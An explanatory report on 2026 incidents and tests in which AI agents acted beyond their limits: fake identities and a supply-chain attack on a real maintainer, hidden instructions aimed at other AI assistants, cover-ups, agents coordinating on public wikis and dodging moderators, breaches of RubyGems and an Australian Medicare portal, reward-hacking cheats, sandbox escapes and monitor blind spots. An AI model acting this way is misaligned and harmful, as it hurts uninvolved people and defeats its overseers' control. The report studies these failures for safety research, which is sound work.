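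Models may also have learned to expect simulations. Many of Anthropic's training tasks use mock websites, so a model that concludes "this isn't real" is usually right. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this conclusion to justify reckless or dishonest actions.

The model's mistaken belief also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's systems for reviewing transcripts after a run flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's run, however, the monitor probably wouldn't have caught the break-in if the model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm it had done. A monitor that judges the actions both with and without the reasoning would be less likely to miss either kind of case.

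### Do newer models behave better?

Only the newest of the three models stopped when it recognised a real target. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, though it warned that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

The three models had different tasks and saw different evidence, and two of them had only one run each. Even if all six runs had been equally likely to end with the model stopping, the single stop would have had a one-in-six chance of coming from the newest model.

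That stop was also unusual. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the research model recognised the company, the model stopped within 10 actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If its decisions depend heavily on earlier ones, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

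Anthropic made a fairer comparison by placing nine models at the same decision points in the three transcripts and sampling their next turn. Mythos 5.1, released after the incidents, held back in roughly 75–85% of replays in all three cases. Claude Opus 5 always held back in the package case but almost never in the research model's case, where the much older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Newer models did better overall, but the improvement was uneven. The replays put each model in the middle of another model's run, so they don't show whether it would have reached the same situation by itself.

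Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which used language models to classify much of it. In September, METR agreed to investigate all four incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods.

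## A test with internet access on purpose: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking test, unlike Irregular, whose tests went online by mistake. Some of AISI's agents used that access to deceive real people.

AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network that mimics real systems, with one already in use. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks the agent could attack and several systems that were off limits, but gave no rules about using the internet. AISI had also turned off the developers' misuse filters for hacking.

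### How AISI counted the actions

AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to "a single sustained line of activity by one agent", with a handful of related actions elsewhere. This activity probably extended over several runs. Each of Mythos 5's nine runs had at least one action, so no single run can account for more than nine of the 19.

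Counting runs is better than counting actions, but the runs weren't fully independent either. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one run, a Mythos 5 agent published the credentials of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the test could use them. GitHub is the site where most open-source projects keep their code. The agent later left instructions for coordinating, and later agents found and used what it had left. This resembles the message board that OpenAI's agents built earlier in July, except that this happened on a public website.

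GPT-5.6 Sol's only flagged run was one of the affected runs. The model used a GitHub access token that another company's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left publicly accessible. It also registered accounts with outside services and made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software on the range. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

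The other five models had no incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaves 20% of the time would still have a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

### Fake identities and a real maintainer

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent looking for a way into the range searched GitHub for projects matching the exercise's theme. It found a small open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and treated it as the intended way in. It then attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding harmful code in software that the target is expected to install.

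The agent researched the project's maintainers and proposed a change containing malicious code. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. It also planted hidden instructions meant to make other people's AI coding assistants run harmful code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

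The agent also contacted people directly, sending messages and files through an online file-transfer service. The Record describes phishing emails to real developers. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated analysis environment, so it did no damage. AISI found no real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

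The agent risked harming strangers by trying to fool the maintainer. Success would almost certainly not have helped it pass, because the project had no connection to the range.

The cover-up and the coordination between agents also set this case apart from the four incidents in Irregular's tests, where Anthropic found neither.

A government body reported the behaviour in this case, and GitHub confirmed that some of it broke the site's terms of service. That makes it hard to believe the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new models. Some commentators suspected this of the recent incidents, according to Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service.

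### Why AISI allowed internet access

AISI left the connection open because the agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. If an agent fails only because it can't get an ordinary hacking tool, the result understates the danger.

The agents had much wider internet access than the test needed. The first reason justifies only limited access, because an agent can download tools without being able to open accounts, publish code or send messages, and the most serious actions depended on those abilities. The second reason could justify much more, since real attackers do invent identities and pressure strangers. But AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks, so it never meant to test those tactics on the public.

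AISI says the risk had seemed acceptable with earlier models and that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It also hadn't thought it needed to tell models with alignment training not to deceive people online.

Outside experts mostly criticised the lack of supervision. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said, "You just don't test without monitoring."

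The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to describing the agents as "going rogue", because "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Her account fits the attacks on the range, but it fits the fake identities less well, since the prompt had specified which networks to attack and the maintainer wasn't on any of them.

Faulty prompts also contributed by leading agents in a number of runs to believe, wrongly, that they could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. These agents had much the same incentive as agents given an impossible task. But AISI found that agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so fixing the prompts would not have stopped all the rule-breaking.

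### Detection and shutdown

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes and soon found the malicious proposal. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

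This was much faster than OpenAI's response to its own alert on July 19. But AISI's hour is counted from the alert, and the unsanctioned behaviour had already begun on July 25. AISI was also fortunate that the agent used Tor, which is unusual enough to attract attention. Ordinary web traffic to GitHub might not have set off an alert, because the agents had permission to be online.

AISI told OpenAI about the incident on August 3 and published its account the next day. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and by October 1 it had tightened its controls enough to resume most of its evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

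### Did the model know that the maintainer was real?

In August AISI couldn't say when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. The agent had written in its reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Those beliefs are compatible, since a tester could put a fictional developer on a real website.

In October, AISI researchers published a closer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It used the summaries that a model writes of its earlier work when a long run no longer fits in its memory. In the original run, these summaries had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model would have continued from its own earlier conclusion without all the evidence.

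The researchers replaced this language with neutral wording and then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. For each version, they started from the point where the model was about to submit the malicious code. They let it continue the task with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

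When given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs that had 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. An explicit order therefore worked far better than stating the facts alone, as it had with Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.

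The model could give the right answer when asked, but didn't act on it. It may have known that the maintainer was real and gone ahead anyway, or it may not have considered the question while it was working. The second explanation probably covers many cases, because explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11–57% of the runs in which a model attacked, across the models tested. Either way, asking a model whether an action is acceptable is a poor way to predict whether it will take it.

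The result depends somewhat on what the models were asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that let it carry on with the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. Many human programmers use Claude, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer was a human or an AI agent. Another argument, which was circular, was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer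 must be part of the exercise.

Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is less telling than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, and a model arguing that the maintainer was real had plenty of good evidence and little need for bad arguments. The comparison between models is more convincing, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. It also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support the change.

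### How likely is this elsewhere?

AISI's 122 runs can't show how often agents would do this in other settings. To get a better idea, the same researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Simulated runs | Runs with attempted delivery |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
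| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Every simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts, so the agent was already stuck, and the 60% figure does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack someone in an ordinary hacking test. In AISI's real test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action of any kind in 21% of its runs. The simulated results still show that the July attack was not a fluke for this model.

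The low figures also need careful interpretation. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, their main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect limited ability more than restraint. Opus 4.8 also ran out of memory before using all its turns in 153 of its 200 runs.

The newer Claude models mostly stopped because they considered the attack harmful or out of scope. But they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

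In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, which was true, so it might behave better with real tools. But its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, and a model can wrongly reach the same conclusion, as Mythos 5 did in July. In 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use, OpenAI has also found models reasoning that they were in a simulation.

All of this evidence concerns hacking exercises, and much of it relies on what models wrote about themselves. AISI and Anthropic also discussed their findings while preparing the separate analyses they published on October 23. In August, AISI had announced that it wanted METR to carry out an independent review. By October it was sharing transcripts and access with METR, but the review had not yet produced published findings.

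## Agents in training runs that reached public websites

Reinforcement learning uses the same kinds of sandbox, task and scorer as a test, but the developer uses the score to adjust the model. If a training task has a gap that would spoil a test result, the model can learn to exploit such gaps and may then do so when it is tested.

In September and October 2026, reports emerged that agents had misused or attacked public websites, often while doing ordinary research tasks. Most of the agents were apparently OpenAI's, and at least some were in training.

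### How a reward spreads a cheat

Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts. At first the model cheats in 1% of its attempts, and cheating works 90% of the time. How quickly cheating spreads depends on how often honest attempts succeed:

| Rounds of training | Cheating if honest attempts succeed 50% of the time | Cheating if they succeed 10% of the time | Cheating if they never succeed |
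|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 45% | 100% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 88% | 100% |

Each round of training multiplies the odds of cheating by the success rate of cheating divided by the success rate of honest work. If cheating succeeds 90% of the time and honest work succeeds 10% of the time, the odds increase ninefold. If the task is impossible, no honest attempt succeeds, so the model has only cheats to imitate.

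Real training changes the model more gradually, mixes many kinds of task, and may penalise cheats the developer has spotted. But the calculation shows why an impossible task can do more damage in training than in a test. A tester can drop the task afterwards, but by the time a developer removes it from training, the model may already have learned from it.

Training also involves many runs. OpenAI's later search for incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An action that an agent takes once in a million runs would happen about 1,000 times in a billion runs.

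### Thousands of messages on a German wiki

From May 11 to July 2, 2026, OpenAI agents exchanged answers on public wikis, mostly DSEWiki, a dormant German site for programmers. TechSpot reports that the researchers who discovered this believe the agents had timed web-research tasks and that OpenAI meant them to read the internet but not write to it. But the wiki's old software accepted edits through the kind of request that normally only fetches a page, so a rule that allowed only reading didn't stop the agents from posting.

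Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports that agents began posting collections of links on DSEWiki on May 24 and that a moderator cleaned them up on June 2. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". Apart from a final burst on July 1 and 2, the activity stopped on June 22, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs.

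The known harm was mostly spam, which the site's moderators had to remove. More worryingly, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents discussed possible attacks on the wiki and ways to impersonate its moderators. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking ability, but the name of one backup page refers to US construction wages, which fits a research task better.

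Published counts vary because they cover different things. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives about 18,000 posts across all the sites examined, roughly 17,000 of them on DSEWiki. The researchers' published data contain 14,666 edits under 3,103 names. The agents chose their own names, so counting names is not a reliable way to count agents.

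Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found the messages in late August. They had started searching the internet for traces of AI agents after the Hugging Face attack. They asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, what kinds of site an agent could post to using only read requests, and it suggested early wikis.

OpenAI has confirmed that the agents on DSEWiki were its own. The researchers had already found related traffic from OpenAI's web-fetching service. Some accounts also had names such as "OpenAIResearcher", though this is weak evidence because anyone can choose a name. A spokesperson told Reuters that the agents' activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident.

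It's still unclear how so many agents found the same wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. If so, deleting the messages would not be enough, because the model would have memorized the site. But Kimi K3, which isn't an OpenAI model, listed this kind of wiki software second when the researchers asked for examples. General knowledge could have led agents to the right kind of site, although it explains less well why so many chose this one.

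It is also unclear why training would encourage an agent to post answers, since posting mostly helps others, while copying can earn the agent a reward. The reason may be that reinforcement learning often gives credit to a run as a whole, rather than to individual actions. If the agents that copied answers also tended to post them, their successes would have reinforced both behaviors.

Other people soon reported that agents had reached more sites. On September 9, Fortune (2026) described a finding by software developer Kenneth DeGraff that agents had searched the web for exposed credentials and used them to get data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The database was meant for public statistics, not sensitive records. Most of the new cases were small and many were unconfirmed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). At that point OpenAI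 had acknowledged only the German wiki.

### RubyGems and Wikimedia

On May 12, the day after the first wiki edits, RubyGems reported a "major malicious attack". RubyGems is the public package registry for the Ruby programming language. It suspended new sign-ups for about four days, according to Slashdot's *Malicious OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign* (2026). The attackers published more than 2,000 packages in May and ran code on the servers of RubyDoc, which generates documentation for Ruby packages (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026)).

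Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx first publicly linked the attack to OpenAI in September, in a second report. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name or author details, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds the packages' similarity to the wiki activity more convincing, because both targeted similar files and used similar tricks.

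Many of the packages used RubyDoc's servers to collect public data from UK government websites. A comment in one described it as a "malicious crawler" for documents from Southwark, a London borough. So the agents seem to have attacked RubyDoc to read sites that were already public, perhaps because OpenAI had restricted their own web access. They also tried to steal RubyGems users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later. It isn't clear whether they got any.

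OpenAI responded that the tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that on September 15 the company was still investigating the researchers' findings. The benign nature of the tasks is not very reassuring. Melanie Mitchell explained the AISI incident by saying that an AI system told to hack will hack, but that explanation doesn't fit a task of collecting council documents, which doesn't call for hacking.

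The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, then checked its own sites. On October 5 it announced that agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without approval, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The edits were not on pages that general readers see. In some of them, agents tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to use Etherpad, a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts, for the same purpose.

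The agents' traffic may have done more harm than their edits. They sent millions of automated requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the free database behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia believes the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, but hasn't established that the agents caused it. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

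Wikimedia found no evidence that agents had stolen data or used its sites to coordinate, although some had left notes there about their tasks. Greig (2026) reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* that OpenAI did not respond to questions from The Record. The edits appear to have started on May 12, the same day as the RubyGems report. Willison (2026) guesses that most of the activity came from the agents that wrote the wiki messages or from similar ones.

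RubyDoc, the citation tool and Etherpad interested the agents, much as OpenAI's package repository had, because each might be able to fetch things for them. Limiting an agent to reading, or to a list of approved sites, is therefore not enough if a site it can reach will relay its requests or store its messages.

### The Medicare portal

The most serious of these cases involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

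The agent had found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records, other personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the Australian government also reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public files.

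OpenAI discovered the breach itself while searching old runs, and had recorded it internally by August 12. It told Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach later that month. Outside researchers would have found this case much harder to detect than the wiki messages, because the agent left its traces on a government server rather than a public page.

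OpenAI named four Australian agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). It later notified the government about a sixth website. On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying the models accessed the sites "in ways they were not directed to". At the same hearing, Anthropic reported that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

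### Which cases came from training?

The Medicare breach is the incident most clearly tied to training. OpenAI said it happened while the company was training an internal model without the safeguards on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) uses the broader phrase "internal training and evaluation" for the Australian incidents as a group.

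It is less certain that the agents in the wiki case were in training. Willison describes them as models in training, but Fortune (2026) describes their tasks as evaluations. OpenAI's statement that the RubyGems tasks were benign doesn't establish whether those runs were training or evaluation, and Wikimedia's findings come from its own sites, where the two would look the same.

An Anthropic case is even harder to classify. On October 9 the company described its agents' activity on live websites without naming the sites. Two people with knowledge of the incidents told the New York Times that agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department didn't process them. The Times passage that Willison quotes leaves it unclear whether the agents were in training, taking a test or doing other work, so the case is evidence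 that agents will submit real forms, but not yet that training taught them to.

OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident also describes an earlier case that did occur during training. On May 13, an agent needed a protein file that was missing. The same missing file had led another agent to leave a note in the package repository the day before. The May 13 agent, which had permission to use the internet, guessed that its task might have come from Hugging Face and used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for the file there.

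On May 26, agents in another research project found six more exposed Hugging Face credentials. The agents used these credentials to create a repository on the site, and one agent set up a small application there to relay its web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but its agents had used other people's credentials on Hugging Face at least twice about two months before that attack.

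### Two cheats that earned a reward

The August report also gives two examples of misbehaviour that OpenAI's training rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. It could send inputs to a hidden copy and check whether its own version gave the same outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where OpenAI kept the hidden copy, used the flaw to reach the program, and copied the program exactly into its submission. The agent earned a reward, and training reinforced this behaviour.

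In the other task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that the post's "updated" time read noon on April 22, 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment and found that its browser ran with administrator privileges. It used these to give itself full control of the system and then changed the time, which also earned a reward.

The first agent avoided the work the task was supposed to teach. The second arguably did what its instructions required, but in a way OpenAI hadn't intended. A careful human worker would probably have reported that the interface couldn't set the time, but a scorer that checks only the time wouldn't reward that answer. OpenAI accepts that the boundary is hard to draw, because developers often want an agent to find a clever shortcut.

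OpenAI tries to fix faulty training tasks, but at this scale it can't easily ensure that every task has an intended solution. Agents were especially likely to probe their environment when tools or internet access were missing or broken, which is also when honest work is least likely to earn a reward.

### What OpenAI's review can and can't show

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched agents' chains of thought, actions and final answers from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In the vast majority of cases, agents found answers on public websites or in version history, as they had on SWE-bench.

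OpenAI also charted how often agents probed off-limits infrastructure during one of the training runs behind the internal research model. The rate rose over the part of training shown. In a similar chart of unauthorised communication between agents, the overall rate stayed roughly flat, but the more serious cases increased sharply. OpenAI drew the serious cases on an expanded scale, which can make them look much more common than they were.

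These charts show what the review detected at different stages of training, but not why the results changed. The model was becoming more capable, so it may have succeeded at things it had tried before or noticed opportunities it had previously missed. The mix of tasks may also have changed. For example, if agents probe their environment in 2% of runs with working tasks and 20% of runs with broken ones, increasing the share of broken tasks from 5% to 25% would raise the overall rate of probing from 2.9% to 6.5%, even with no change in how the model behaves on either kind of task.

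Chains of thought are also an imperfect record. AISI found that models often cheated without first reasoning about it, so a review that relies on written reasoning could miss such cases. If a model starts to explain itself more openly during training, the measured rate can rise while its behaviour stays the same. OpenAI had also tuned its search to find behaviour like that in the July incident, but that alone wouldn't make the measured rate rise over time if OpenAI searched the whole training run in the same way.

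The two examples are stronger evidence of a cause because OpenAI knows that the agents received a reward, but they don't establish how much those rewards affected later behaviour, or whether the Hugging Face attack would have happened without them. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the July message board. It believes that training reinforced agents' use of improvised channels, and that this probably made the idea of the board more obvious to them, but this belief rests on the same review of past runs. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into real systems during Irregular's tests, so something peculiar to one OpenAI training run can't be the whole explanation.

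A developer could measure the effect of reward by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks, rewarding detected cheats in only one, and comparing how the copies behave on new tasks. Anthropic's later experiment with Mythos 5 came closer to this by varying how much practice the model had at accepting failure. OpenAI could also run saved versions of its model from different stages of training on one fixed set of tasks, which would at least rule out a change in the tasks as the reason for the rise.

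## Controlled tests of whether models stay within bounds

Controlled tests, which give several models the same fixed set of tasks, avoid some of the problems that make the incidents hard to interpret. In Irregular's tests, the models had different tasks and mostly one run each, and in AISI's July test, some agents had read what others had left online. In a controlled test, the tester chooses the number of runs, can change one detail at a time, and can use a harmless decoy in place of a real company's server. But the situations are artificial, and the model may notice.

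### Telling a model to escape

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandboxed computer and, if it succeeded, to find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model escaped, gained broad internet access from a system that was meant to reach only a few services, and sent the message. According to Futurism, the researcher learned of the escape from an unexpected email.

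So far the model had done roughly what the user asked. Nobody had specifically requested broad internet access, but the model could hardly have sent a message without some outside connection. It then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

The sandboxed computer was separate from the machines that held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The model didn't show that it could reach its weights or Anthropic's internal systems, so it was still far from being able to run independently of the company.

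The escape is evidence that the model could leave a sandbox, but not that it would do so uninvited, because the user had told it to escape. The posts are better evidence of an inclination to act uninvited, but a single episode isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen. SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduced in March, also measures ability, by testing whether agents can break out of containers, a common kind of sandbox.

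### Tempting a model out of a weak sandbox

Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November, measures whether models will leave their sandbox without being told to. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish.

*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 sandboxes in which the model gets an ordinary software job. The bait for leaving the sandbox is a credential, a file or a service that resembles the internet. The prompt never says that the model may leave, but it may mention a deadline or warn about the consequences of failure. Anthropic combined these elements into more than 1,700 fixed scenarios and ran six Claude models on them without the safeguards it adds to its products.

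*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) explains that the weak sandboxes run inside a stronger one, so a model that escapes a weak sandbox should still be unable to reach real systems. Irregular's tests had no second barrier between the models and the internet.

Siren records separately whether a model tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use is "misaligned", meaning that no reasonable reading of the task would allow it. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

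Anthropic had published a different set of figures two weeks earlier, when it released Mythos 5.2. They count how often a model used credentials or files from outside its weakened sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Faisal describes this as a separate test with more than 1,800 scenarios:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside material | Approximate number out of 1,800 |
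|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 702 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 56 |

The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which could easily be chance, but the drop from Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. The result is also relevant to Fable 5.2, the version open to all users, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

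The 3.1% is not the rate at which Mythos 5.2 leaves its sandbox. In Siren, the newest models reached outside at least six times as often as that. Reaching outside can do harm by itself if the sandbox is connected to real systems, as it was in Irregular's tests.

Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models do better. 杨 reports that Anthropic's researchers suspect the cause is a combination of training examples and reinforcement learning tasks about respecting boundaries. This explanation would fit Anthropic's experiment with Mythos 5, in which more practice at accepting failure made the model's reasoning less biased.

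Siren's rates don't predict how often models escape in ordinary use, because every scenario contains a weak barrier and a reason to cross it. But the behaviour has also occurred outside Siren. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

### Coding tasks that no honest agent can pass

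*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures whether a model will break the rules of a task to pass its tests, whereas sandbox tests measure whether it crosses a technical boundary. The benchmark uses coding problems from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with the tests altered to contradict the written description.

Suppose the description asks for a function that adds two numbers. In the "one-off" version of the benchmark, a test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. An agent that follows the description will fail both versions. To pass, it has to do something like edit the tests or write code that detects the faulty case and returns the wrong answer.

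Because these tasks are deliberately impossible, the pass rate is the cheating rate, and researchers can measure it without searching transcripts. This is a big advantage over tasks that are impossible by accident. Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, so a pass on one of them could still reflect impressive hacking skill.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, on which honest work always failed. A model that cheats only when it is stuck could score 76% on these tasks and still cheat very rarely on a benchmark with sound tasks. The result is also from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so the figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current models.

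One could object that the models weren't cheating, because programmers often treat the tests as the final word on what a program should do, and a model might reasonably think the description is out of date. This objection is fairly strong for the one-off version if the prompt doesn't say which to follow. It is weaker for the conflicting version, where no consistent program can satisfy both tests, and it mostly fails once the prompt tells the model to stop and report a contradiction. In one experiment, strict instructions of this kind reduced GPT-5's cheating from around 90% to about 1%.

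Developers now use similar tests before releasing a model. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 includes a section on impossible tasks and another on the model's willingness to publish harmful content on public package registries. Mythos 5 published such content in Irregular's test.

### How much the instructions matter

Siren makes it possible to compare the effects of different instructions, because Anthropic could change part of a prompt and run the same scenarios again. Faisal gives these results for how often models reached outside:

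| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about failure | Rate moved by at most 6 percentage points |
| Remove text giving the model broad authority over its machine, or telling it to search thoroughly and report what it checked | Rate fell by 23–26 points in five of six models |
| Add a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Rate fell by 7–33 points |
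| Name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its boundary | Models were 68–96% less likely to reach outside |
| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and automatic checks on commands | Rate fell to 0–3.7% |

Pressure had surprisingly little effect. Sentences that could be read as permission, even an ordinary request to be thorough, had much more. A tester who writes such a sentence to get the model's best work may also encourage it to look outside the sandbox.

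The reporting tool gives a model an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. In Anthropic's replays of the research model's run, letting the model end a broken task had a similar effect.

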